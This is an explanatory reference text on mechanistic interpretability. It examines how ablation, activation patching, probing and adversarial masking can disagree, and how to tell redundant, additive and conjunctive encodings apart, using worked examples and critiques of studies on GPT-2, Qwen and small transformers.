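Even if a drop is specific, the ablated subspace may hold only part of what the behaviour needs. To decide when to break a line, Claude counts the characters, compares the count with the line width to estimate the remaining room, and then compares that room with the length of the next word. Many attention heads each supply part of the count. The ablation therefore shows where the model keeps the count, but not which components compute it or where the model decides to start a new line.

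### Carrying the answer or supporting the computation

A component can matter because it carries information about the prompt, or because later layers malfunction without it, like the constant x in the opening example on replacement values. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, try to distinguish the two by replacing a component's output at the last token, once with zero and once with its output on another prompt, a form of activation patching. They choose the other prompt from the ten that most closely match the original in difficulty and in how much each layer contributes to the answer.

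With Y as the margin, each intervention gets the score

E[(Y intact − Y altered)²] / (2 × variance of Y)

and the researchers subtract the zero score from the swap score. A positive result means that wrong content does more harm than no content, so they classify the component as a carrier of content. A negative result means that absence does more harm, so they classify it as support, which they call "substrate". They exclude components with a score above 1, because that suggests that the intervention has pushed the model into an abnormal state.

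Swapping in a block's output from another prompt can lead to very different conclusions from zeroing it. Guo and colleagues divided GPT-2 small into 24 blocks, one attention block and one MLP per layer, and tested it on 500 pairs of factual prompts. The first layer's MLP is first in their ranking but ninth by zero ablation, and swapping its output does 2.31 times as much damage as zeroing it. In one example, replacing its output on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moves the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th.

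However, the MLP does not seem to store the fact. The swap score was 0.214 when the two prompts had different subjects and asked for different relations, such as ownership and location. It fell to 0.081 when they asked for the same relation, but only to 0.172 when they had the same subject. So the MLP mainly conveys what kind of fact the prompt asks for. Only one attention layer has run by this point, and much of what the MLP conveys may be only the last word of the prompt ("by" or "in"). The pattern reverses for the attention block in layer 9, where using the same subject reduced the score from 0.067 to 0.014.

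Holding the outputs of the last few layers at their intact values also undid 82 per cent of the early swap's effect, so most of the damage reaches the answer through those layers. A researcher who looked only at the size of the drop might miss this and locate the behaviour in the first layer.

On name completion, the same MLP has a negative result, so whether a component plays a content or support role depends on the task.

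Suppose later layers respond linearly to the component. Let C be the variance of its contribution to the margin and N the square of its constant contribution. Ignoring their shared denominator, the swap score is 2C and the zero score is C + N, as in the first two rows of the replacement-value table. The swap score minus the zero score is then C − N, which is positive only if the variance is larger than the squared constant contribution.

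A negative result therefore doesn't show that a component lacks content. If C = 4 and N = 9, the scores are 8 and 13, and the component counts as support even though it might carry the whole answer. A better summary would report C and N separately.

The linear model also fits the first MLP poorly. The ratio 2C / (C + N) can't exceed 2, but the measured ratio is 2.31. Guo and colleagues allow for deviations from the model, but the deviation here seems large. Under the linear model, mean ablation also can't do more damage than zero ablation, but their reported differences imply scores of about 0.11 for mean ablation and 0.08 for zero ablation, compared with 0.18 for the swap.

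They also cite a positive difference between swapping and mean ablation as confirmation that the MLP carries content. But under their model, this difference equals C, which can't be negative, so any component whose contribution varies would pass the check, including one they would classify as support. The measurement still shows that wrong content does more harm than missing content, but it doesn't establish a clean division between content and support.

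### Silencing and lesions in songbirds

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they disable part of a brain. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a region involved in song immediately disrupts singing, but the birds recover from the deficit caused by permanently destroying it. The immediate effect is not good evidence that the song is stored there. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, and those circuits have time to recover after a permanent lesion.

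Ablation in a transformer is more like sudden silencing than a lesion, because training adapted the later layers to an intact network and their weights stay fixed during the test. Keeping the ablation in place and training the model a little more would be closer to a lesion. If the behaviour returned quickly, the original drop might have come mainly from disruption to later layers. But further training could also rebuild the missing information elsewhere, so recovery wouldn't prove that the intact model could produce the behaviour without the subspace.

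Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a component performs and derive predictions from that claim. They should specify where and when an intervention's effects will appear, which later quantities will change and how, and which will stay roughly the same. For a claim that a behaviour is located in a particular subspace, the main alternative explanations and their controls are:

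| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The replacement value disrupts later layers | Repeat the ablation with the mean and with an optimal constant |
| The subspace is simply large | Remove random subspaces of equal dimension and other subspaces of equal variance |
| The whole model has got worse | Measure unrelated behaviours of similar difficulty |
| The subspace supports the computation but doesn't carry the relevant content | Swap in its component from prompts that differ only in that content |
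| The behaviour depends on the subspace but happens elsewhere | Hold later components at their intact outputs and see how much of the damage disappears |

An experiment on two subspaces should apply the same controls to the interaction as well as to the single drops. A researcher can repeat the four arms, keeping A but replacing B with a random subspace matched to it for dimension or variance. If the interaction is just as large with the random subspace, the original interaction isn't evidence of a special relationship between A and B.

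## Why can patching and ablation disagree about the same subspace?

Patching a subspace can change a model's answer even when ablating the same subspace does not. Self-repair is one possible reason, but the two operations also measure different quantities, so they can disagree even if no other component responds to either of them.

### A difference and a level

Khemais derives the two quantities for a *carrier*, which is one direction together with a coefficient α that depends on the prompt. The model's answer depends on the sign of a score, and each carrier adds βα to it, where β is how strongly the score responds to that direction. Call the prompt the model is running on the receiver, and the prompt that supplies the patched value the donor. Then

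change from patching = β × (α on the donor − α on the receiver)

change from ablating = −β × (α on the receiver)

Patching measures the difference between two prompts, while ablation measures the carrier's level on one prompt.

Suppose the score is the sum of two carriers, each with β = 1. Each is −1 on the receiver and +2 on the donor, so the scores are −2 and +4, and the threshold between the two answers is 0. Patching either carrier into the receiver adds 3, which raises the score to +1 and flips the answer. Ablating either one adds only 1, which raises the score to −1 and leaves the answer unchanged. Patching one carrier in the other direction, from the receiver into the donor, lowers the score from +4 to +1, which doesn't flip the answer either.

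The encoding is additive, although Khemais attributes this pattern to redundancy. The margin for the receiver's answer is 2. Ablating either subspace alone lowers it by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 2, so the interaction is zero.

Either patching or ablation can have the larger effect. In the table, the two prompts are equally common, and mean ablation uses the average of the two values.

| Level on receiver | Level on donor | Change from patching | Change from zero ablation | Change from mean ablation |
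|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +1.5 |
| 0 | +3 | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| −5 | −5 | 0 | +5 | 0 |

With two equally common prompts, mean ablation always changes the score by half as much as patching. Mean ablation only removes the evidence for one answer, while patching also adds evidence for the other. Using the mean therefore removes the disagreement about carriers that never vary, as in the last row. However, patching can still flip an answer that mean ablation does not change.

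Patching can also fail to distinguish redundant from additive codes. In the lunch example, the redundant code computes sign(a + b) and the additive code computes a/2 + b/2. On a prompt where Anna paid, a and b are both +1:

| Operation | Redundant score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ablate A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A from a "Ben" prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A and B from a "Ben" prompt | −1 | −1 |

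The two formulas agree whenever each component is +1 or −1, so swapping components between an "Anna" prompt and a "Ben" prompt can't distinguish them. Ablation can, because it removes one component without replacing it with the value for the opposite answer. Patching from a prompt that doesn't settle who paid might also distinguish them, if it brings the component close to zero.

### Tests on small networks

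Khemais tested the theory on small four-layer transformers that look up values. Each prompt lists three key-value pairs, followed by a marker and a displayed key. One marker means the displayed key is the real one (a plain prompt), and the other means the network must first decode it with a fixed substitution (a coded prompt).

In one network, patching the first-layer MLP's output between the two kinds of prompt flipped 85 per cent of the answers. The median patch moved the score 1.043 times the distance to the donor's own score. But when a low-rank subspace was removed from the same MLP's weights, the network still answered 57 per cent of coded prompts correctly. Khemais concludes that the site is sufficient under patching but far from necessary under ablation.

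The ablation result doesn't clearly support the second half of that conclusion. After the ablation, 99.3 per cent of the answers were either correct or what the network would give if it took the coded key literally. A network that chose between those two readings at random would be right about half the time, so 57 per cent accuracy could mean that the ablated network can barely tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Accuracy on plain prompts after the same ablation would help settle this.

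A second network shows how ablating a carrier's level can complicate a joint ablation:

| Removed | Plain prompts wrongly decoded | Coded prompts answered correctly | Coded prompts taken literally | Plain prompts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One first-layer head | 93% | 96.3% | – | – |
| The head and its layer's MLP | – | – | 97.7% | 99.7% |

Removing the head makes the network decode nearly every key, but removing both the head and the MLP makes it decode almost none. On plain prompts, removing the head alone therefore causes severe damage, while removing both causes very little. The reverse is true on coded prompts. A researcher who tested only one kind of prompt would get a misleading estimate of how the head and the MLP interact.

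Khemais's measurements suggest why. The jointly removed carriers' average contribution across the two kinds of prompt had a magnitude of 6.3 logits, and the network's average score had a magnitude of 4.2. If these have the same sign, removing the carriers moves the average score from 4.2 to −2.1, which favours the opposite reading. Replacing each carrier with its mean over the two kinds of prompt would remove the difference between them without shifting the average score, at least if the carriers' effects add.

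### A separation that did not hold up

The theory assumes that removing one carrier doesn't change what the others write. Khemais tested this by comparing the scores the theory predicts after an ablation with the edited network's actual scores, first for 14 combinations of removed carriers. The theory predicted the network's answers well whenever the largest error in the score was below about 6.8 logits, and badly whenever it was above about 9.9. No combination fell in between.

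This separation failed when Khemais tested all 39 combinations, 25 of them new. Nine broke the rule, and seven fell inside the supposedly empty band. Three of the original 14 moved to the other side of the threshold when he measured them again on new prompts. He withdrew the claim of a threshold and kept the weaker claim that larger errors in the score go with worse predictions of the answer (a rank correlation of −0.83).

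The weaker claim does little to show that the theory describes these networks well. Both quantities compare the same prediction with the same edited network, one by score and the other by answer, so we would expect them to be correlated.

### Gaps in a pretrained model

Khemais's companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, compares patching and ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It uses five pairs of prompts that swap which of two people gave an item to the other. For each pair, it searches 364 heads and MLPs and selects six sites that, when patched together, move one prompt's score towards the other's. It then sets the same six sites to zero.

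The third column below is the paper's gap between the effects of patching and zeroing. The last two columns show how much of the original difference between the two prompts remained when the sites were zeroed on both. The "predicted" values are this reference's own calculation.

| Names | Share of difference moved by patching | Gap | Difference left after zeroing, predicted | Difference left after zeroing, measured |
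|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 | 0.245 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.037 | 0.224 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.000 | 0.761 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.327 | 0.396 |

The gaps of 0.224 to 0.852 are hard to interpret by themselves. The comparison favours patching because the search chose sites for their effect under patching. Some gap is also normal. Suppose the two prompts have scores of +g and −g, and the six sites hold the whole difference. Patching then moves the score by 2g, while removing the information moves it by g. If the paper scales both effects by the total difference, this alone would produce a gap of 0.5. The paper says that no theorem predicts how large the gap should be.

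The last two columns are a better test. If the sites' contributions simply add to everything else in the score, the share of the difference left after zeroing them should be 1 minus the share moved by patching, whatever their levels. The measured share is larger than this in all five cases, so the distinction between difference and level can't be the whole explanation in Qwen. The sites' effect must also depend on the state of the rest of the network.

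Patching and ablation disagree most for Anna and Mike. Patching the six sites shifts the score fully, but zeroing them leaves three-quarters of the difference. A backup mechanism that becomes active when the sites are zeroed would produce this pattern, but so could other nonlinear effects of zeroing them.

### Patching a direction the model does not use

Patching can also exaggerate a subspace's importance by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a single direction can combine a *disconnected* part, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with a *dormant* part, which can affect the output but hardly varies between inputs. Patching along this direction uses the variation in the disconnected part to push the dormant part to a new value, which changes the output.

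Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden activation h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The signal normally travels through h₃, since the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching the direction halfway between those two, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the receiver's activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's output even though h₃ is still 1.

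Single ablation doesn't expose the problem either. Call v subspace A, and let B be the other diagonal of the same plane, (1, −1, 0)/√2. For x = 1:

| Removed | Activation | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | – |
| A | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| A and B | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Removing A alone destroys the output, so A passes both a patching test and an ablation test. Only the joint ablation shows that the network can work without the plane containing A. The interaction is zero, so a researcher has to look at the three drops themselves.

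Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. To complete the task, the model uses the position of the repeated name (first or second), which heads in layers 7 and 8 send to the name-mover heads. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

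They then split each direction into a part that later weights can read (in their *row space*) and a part that those weights multiply to zero (in their *null space*). The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so the null space of its output weights has at least 2,304 dimensions. In the residual stream, every direction can affect at least one later component. For the stream, Makelov and colleagues therefore used the query matrices of the three name-mover heads, which determine where those heads attend. Together, these matrices read 192 dimensions of the stream.

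The table shows the average fall in the margin between the two names, as a percentage of the margin in the intact model. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the wrong name scores higher on average.

| Patched | MLP hidden activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Its null-space part only | 0 | 13.9 |
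| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly helps the correct name. The residual-stream direction keeps about nine-tenths of its effect without its disconnected part, which is good evidence that the model normally uses it. The 13.9 per cent figure shows that the split isn't exact for the residual stream, probably because other heads also read from the directions that the name-movers don't.

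A model can use a direction even when a large part of it is disconnected. If an MLP holds (s, s) and later weights use only the first coordinate, half the squared length of the direction (1, 1) is disconnected, but patching only its row-space part still transfers s in full. Checking whether the effect remains after the disconnected part is removed is therefore more informative than measuring how large that part is.

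The problem also affects fact editing. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL's MLPs that change which fact the model recalls, but the effect disappears when they remove the disconnected part. They also showed that some small edits to an MLP's weights work in nearly the same way. This would explain earlier findings that researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't appear to store it.

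Makelov and colleagues expect a direction of this kind in nearly every MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Patching these MLPs one at a time could therefore make a single signal look redundant, as if the model had stored copies of it in many layers.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop distributed alignment search, object to calling these directions illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

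The toy network shows why the definition is open to dispute. We can write its output as a sum of contributions along any set of axes we choose, and nothing in the arithmetic makes one set correct. Along the original coordinates, the contributions are 0, 0 and x, so the third coordinate, h₃, appears to carry the signal. Along A, B and h₃, they are x, −x and x. On this description, A carries the signal as much as h₃ does, and B cancels A's contribution.

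Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in a real transformer the same change of axes would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. They argue that components such as heads and MLPs are meaningful units because they tend to have different functions. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains strong signals that almost exactly cancel out.

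Overfitting to the training data is unlikely to explain the main result, because Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. They did find that overfitting becomes a problem when the training data contain only a few names. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a successful patch can't show that the trained MLP learned to carry the variable.

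Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no general account of what a true mechanistic explanation is. Without one, researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether two cancelling signals are part of the mechanism.

### Patching in two directions

Patching a component can give different results depending on which prompt the model runs on. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two common procedures. A researcher can run the model on a corrupted prompt and *restore* one component to its value on a clean prompt, or run it on the clean prompt and *corrupt* that component.

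Write Y(rest, component) for the score, where each of the two can be in its clean or corrupted state. Then

restoring effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

corrupting effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

The paper calls these the pure and the natural indirect effect. Their difference is an interaction term:

INT = corrupting effect − restoring effect

The disagreement between patching and ablation measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Suppose the component supplies m and the rest of the model supplies r, and each is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted.

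| Later layers compute | Restoring effect | Corrupting effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + r | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(m, r) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| m × r | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Restoring one part misses its contribution if it works only in combination with another part, because the other part is still corrupted. If the part is redundant, corrupting it misses its contribution because the other copy is still clean. If we treat the component and the rest of the model as A and B, and corrupt them instead of deleting them, then D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B) equals −INT, so its sign is the opposite of the interaction in the four arms.

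Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction term, INT, is zero when the score is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) of the residual stream across the four runs. More generally, when the function is smooth, the size of INT is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves between prompts, how far everything that bypasses the component moves, and the maximum curvature of the function that later layers compute. Prompts that differ only slightly therefore tend to give a small INT.

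The disagreement at the start of this section can occur even in an affine model. In the example with two carriers, restoring and corrupting a carrier each change the score by 3, so INT is zero, but ablation on the receiver changes it by only 1. A small interaction term shows that the two kinds of patching agree with each other, but ablation may still give a different result.

### What the interaction term hides in GPT-2

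The choice of prompts affects how closely the two procedures agree. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by one word, the rankings of heads by restoring effect and by corrupting effect correlate at 0.996. On name completion, the correlation is 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, but 0.509 when it uses three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation is 0.15.

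When the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names, restoring the name-mover head L9H9 raises the margin by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting it lowers the margin by only 0.294, so INT is −2.281. A researcher who only corrupted heads one at a time would greatly underestimate how much L9H9 can raise the margin. Conversely, heads that detect the repeated name have almost no effect when restored alone, because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name.

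A negative INT doesn't identify the component that makes up for the loss. The four documented backup heads that behave most like name-movers all have a negative INT, but for three of them, corrupting the name-movers too changes the head's effect by at most 0.02 logits. Another backup, L10H2, has an INT of only −0.07, but its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31. INT averages over a component's relationships with the whole network, so separating them still requires testing particular pairs or groups.

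Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting all 144 heads did less damage than corrupting only the 26 heads in the name-completion circuit. The margin fell by 3.68 logits when all the heads were corrupted, 4.75 when only the circuit was, and 1.44 when only the other 118 heads were. Those 118 heads support the correct name when the circuit is intact and push towards the wrong name when it is corrupted. The interaction of about −2.5 therefore reflects more than the two groups losing the same information, although its sign alone would indicate a shared load.

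## Which further tests separate redundant from distributed encoding?

Ablation, probing and patching each give the same result for some different encodings, but which encodings they fail to distinguish varies by test. A researcher who runs several tests on the same two subspaces can therefore rule out encodings that no single test could.

### Six encodings and six tests

In the lunch example, let a and b be the components in subspaces A and B on a prompt where Anna paid. The model might store the name in any of six ways. The numbers are invented, and the intact score for Anna is 1 in every case.

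| Encoding | What A and B hold | Later layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| Single location | A holds the name, B something unrelated | a |
| Active copies | Both hold the name | a + b, capped at ±1 |
| Dormant backup | A holds the name; B is 0 until more than 60% of A is gone, then holds the name | a + b, capped at ±1 |
| Additive code | Both hold the name | a/2 + b/2 |
| Conjunctive code | A: was the payer named first? B: was Anna named first? | a × b |
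| Unused copy | Both hold the name | a |

The dormant backup sits in a later layer than A, so it can respond when A is removed. The copies use a cap instead of the earlier sign function, because the sign function's output doesn't change until a component is completely removed. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) shows how a network can build this cap. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, gives 1 when either input is 1. The paper builds this into a tiny transformer with two heads, and none of the three discovery methods it tests finds both heads.

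Each cell with two values gives A first, then B. The last column uses values from a prompt where Ben paid.

| Encoding | Single drops | Joint drop | Score with only A / only B kept | Drop with half of A removed | Can a fresh probe read the name from B? | Fall after swapping A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single location* | 1 / 0 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0.5 | No | 2 / 0 |
| Active copies† | 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 / 1 |
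| Dormant backup† | 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.5 | Only once A is gone | 2 / 0 |
| Additive code | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes | 1 / 1 |
| Conjunctive code | 1 / 1 | 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 | No | 2 / 0 or 0 / 2 |
| Unused copy* | 1 / 0 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0.5 | Yes | 2 / 0 |

\* These two rows differ only in the probe column.
† These two rows have the same single drops, joint drop and keep-only scores.

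The joint drop is 1 in every row, so it can't distinguish between the rows. It only shows that A and B together account for the behaviour.

Within the plane of A and B, keeping only A is the same as removing B, so the keep-only column repeats the single drops. The keep-only test adds information when it also removes other parts of the stream. If B is a dormant backup, it might then fail, because the test could remove the source B would have copied the name from.

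When the score is proportional to A, removing half of A causes half of A's full drop. In the capped row with active copies, removing half of A lowers the total from 2 to 1.5, which is still above the cap, so the score doesn't change. In the capped row with the dormant backup, the score falls to 0.5 because B hasn't switched on yet, and removing the rest of A switches B on and brings the score back to 1. If the backup grew steadily with the damage, as GPT-2 small's backups do on average, removing half of A would cause no drop. The researcher would then need the probe or the freezing test to tell the backup from an active copy.

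The probe can't separate additive shares from full copies, because it can read the name from either.

The conjunctive code produces two patterns under swapping. A "Ben" prompt must differ from the "Anna" prompt in exactly one of the two facts. If it differs in A's fact, swapping A reverses the answer and swapping B does nothing. If it differs in B's fact, swapping B reverses the answer and swapping A does nothing. Averaged over many pairs, each swap lowers the score by 1, the same drop expected from copies and additive shares, so the researcher has to look at individual pairs to tell the conjunctive code from the other two.

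Copies and additive shares are two ends of a scale. Suppose each subspace contributes s to a total that later layers cap at 1, with s between 0.5 and 1. Removing one subspace gives a drop of 1 − s and removing both gives a drop of 1, so the interaction is 2s − 1. This matches the additive row at s = 0.5 and the active-copies row at s = 1. At s = 0.7, the single drops are 0.3 and the interaction is +0.4, so the encoding is partly redundant. At s = 1, we could describe the encoding as two full copies or as two shares that add up to twice what later layers use. Both descriptions give the same score for every a and b, so no test on that score can separate them.

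### Patching in both directions

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between corrupting and restoring a component to classify connections. It describes a circuit (the components and connections behind a behaviour) as a combination of three gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs and corresponds to the conjunctive code, an OR gate needs any one of them and corresponds to the redundant code, and an ADDER sums them and corresponds to the additive code.

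Corrupting one input reveals AND gates and restoring one reveals OR gates, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also explains. Either procedure reveals ADDERs. Chen and colleagues therefore build one circuit by corrupting inputs and another by restoring them. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the first circuit, OR if only in the second, and ADDER if in both.

Their analysis helps explain why published circuits tend to leave out copies. Most discovery methods work by corrupting, and the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs only one input to each OR gate.

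The two circuits need comparable cut-offs. Suppose an additive connection changes the score by 0.5 whether it is corrupted or restored, but the corrupting circuit keeps effects above 0.4 and the restoring circuit keeps effects above 0.6. The connection then appears only in the corrupting circuit and is mislabelled as AND. Chen and colleagues propose a misalignment score to detect this.

The corrupted value may be a bigger problem. The gates switch between 1 and 0, but a common way to corrupt a component is to give it its value from an input with a different answer. As noted earlier, such swaps can't distinguish active copies from additive shares, so the method labels copies ADDER too. It also misses the dormant backup, because b is 0 on both prompts.

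Two later papers, *CLUE* (2025) and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), reuse the classification. *CLUE*, which is meant to make a model forget specific information, treats ADDER connections as OR gates in the circuit to erase and as AND gates in the circuit to keep. This is cautious because disabling an OR gate requires removing all its inputs, while preserving an AND gate requires keeping all of them.

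### Rank counts dimensions, not copies

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* tries to separate redundant from distributed encoding without first choosing two subspaces. In the rank-restoration test described earlier, rank 4 restores 95 per cent of the effect at layer 0, while layers 9 and 10 need about rank 256. The paper interprets this as redundant encoding in early layers and distributed encoding in late layers.

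Rank can't support this conclusion alone, because it counts the independent ways in which the contribution varies. Here are some invented cases, where s is a signal:

| What the units write | Rank | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| One unit writes s | 1 | Single location |
| 180 units each write s, and later layers cap the total at s | 1 | Redundant |
| 180 units each write s/180, and later layers use the sum | 1 | Additive |
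| 256 independent signals, one unit for each | 256 | No copies |
| 256 independent signals, two units for each, either of which is enough | 256 | Redundant |

Perfect copies never raise the rank, even if they write in orthogonal directions. Two copies of a signal s give the vector (s, s), which stays on one line as s varies.

In the paper's other measurements, deleting any one unit at layer 0 has almost no effect, which rules out a single location. For each operation, there is also a unit whose activation correlates with that operation at above 0.9. This shows that the information is present in individual units, but not that later layers need only a few of them. Deleting a random half of the units would test this. If the loss barely changed, half of the units would be enough and the encoding would be redundant. If the loss rose by a large part of the increase caused by deleting all the units,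 additive shares would be more likely.

In layers 9 and 10, the best single unit has a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7 with an operation, so it explains 16 to 49 per cent of the variance. This is better evidence for a distributed code than the rank of 256, because it shows no unit holds a whole operation. However, a group of units that together compute an operation could still have a duplicate elsewhere.

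The rank of 256 may also be too high. In every layer, one pattern accounts for 74 to 90 per cent of the variance in the units' activations, but at layer 10 the rank-1 approximation restores only 3.7 per cent of the loss. The paper doesn't explain how it chooses the r directions. If it adds them in order of variance, many that don't matter may come before those that do. For example, if only one direction mattered and it ranked 200th by variance, the test would give a rank of 200, although one direction would be enough. Adding directions in order of their effect on the loss would avoid this.

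A whole layer's rank also combines different kinds of encoding. At layer 10, one unit detects newlines perfectly on held-out text, while a detector for clause and sentence boundaries is spread over 21 units.

The paper trains another version of the model with a penalty on units that activate together. Changing a concept takes a median of 562 units in the original model but one in the penalized model, which does no worse on the paper's language tests. These results come from one training run per setting. Deleting single units in the penalized model would be a useful control. If replication caused the near-zero drops in the original model, some single deletions in the penalized model should cause clear drops.

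### Five heads that write position

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes a positional code in GPT-2 small that falls between redundant and distributed. The model adds a learned position vector to each token's initial vector. Five heads, four in layer 1 and one in layer 2, then write the position again in mostly new directions. Only 0.2 to 18.8 per cent of the variance in each head's positional write lies in the ten main directions of the original code.

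Three of the heads do this without copying position from another token. They attend almost entirely to the start-of-text token, whose contents never change. The exact amount of attention depends on the current position, so the size of what they copy encodes that position.

Adler and colleagues measure how far the heads' write directions overlap, from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). The overlap ranges from 0.02 for L1H8 and L2H7 to 0.61 for L1H2 and L1H10. Even the lowest value is above the 0.004 expected for random subspaces. Adler and colleagues call this a "partially redundant bus", with a few shared channels and some private ones.

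These overlaps show where the heads write, but not whether one head can replace another. L1H8 and L2H7 use almost separate directions, but both write the position, so they could be copies. L1H2 and L1H10 share most of their directions, but each might supply half of what later layers need. The overlap also affects how to run the single ablations. About 85 per cent of L1H10's positional write lies in L1H2's directions, so projecting those directions out of the stream would remove most of both heads' signals, whereas deleting only L1H2's write would leave L1H10's intact.

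Adler and colleagues tested the five heads together. They found 20 directions that capture 88 per cent of the variance in the heads' combined positional output, and removed those directions from the heads' outputs.

| Directions removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| The 20 positional directions, from the five heads | 0.0117 |
| The same directions, from layer-1 heads that don't write position there | 0.0003 |
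| 20 random directions | 0.0011 |

They emphasise that the effect is 38 times that of the first control, but the heads in that control write little in those directions, so there was little to remove. The effect is about 11 times as large as with random directions.

The loss rose even though the original position code stayed in the stream throughout, and it rose most for tokens inside numbers (0.028 nats). The original code behaves like the unused copy in the table, or at best like a poor substitute, for whatever the five heads' code supports. The overall effect is small, so other uses of position may still depend on the original code.

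The experiment removes the five heads' positional writes only jointly, so it can't show whether each head holds a full copy of the positional information or only part of it. The next step would be to remove each head's write alone, then remove writes in pairs, L1H2 with L1H10 and L1H8 with L2H7.

*Retrieval and competition* (2026) finds a similar arrangement in a protein model whose task is to predict the amino acid methionine at the start of a protein. Several heads in early and middle layers supply position information to one later head that reads it out. The paper ablates different groups of heads at the first position and also gives them first-position signals elsewhere. It describes their effects as largely independent, which fits an additive code better than a set of copies.

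### Random and adversarial masks

Removing every supposedly unimportant part at once can mislead, because some of the parts may cancel each other out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that divides a model's weights into simple pieces. In a small language model with 67 million parameters, the method finds about 10,000 pieces in use, of which about 205 on average matter at any one token.

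For each token, a trained function gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a mask m, where g ≤ m ≤ 1. A piece with importance 1 must stay, while a piece with importance 0 can be kept, removed or partly removed. The output should stay nearly the same for any permitted combination of masks.

Suppose two pieces cancel, so that the margin is 2 + 3m_A − 3m_B:

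| m_A | m_B | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |

A fixed joint ablation compares only the first two rows, which suggests that neither piece matters. Setting both masks to random numbers between 0 and 1 typically changes the margin by about 1.2, which shows that this conclusion is wrong.

Random masks can still miss damage when there are many pieces, because the errors from masking different pieces partly cancel. Suppose there are 100 cancelling pairs, each able to move the margin by 0.1. Random masks would typically move it by about 0.4, while the worst combination would move it by 10. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also use adversarial masks, which an optimiser adjusts to do as much damage as possible.

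They give a more extreme example of a decomposition that would pass a fixed joint ablation test. Someone could invent a separate piece for each training input that reproduces the model's output only on that input, and call it unimportant on all others. One final piece could make the total equal the original weights. For each training input, removing all the "unimportant" pieces at once would leave the output unchanged, but the pieces would form a lookup table that does not explain how the model works. Requiring the output to stay the same whichever "unimportant" pieces are removed rules this out, because pieces invented for other inputs would interfere when left in.

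The trained decomposition is only partly robust. Its KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 nats after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can combine many tiny interferences that would never matter in practice. They have no firm rule for how much robustness to require.

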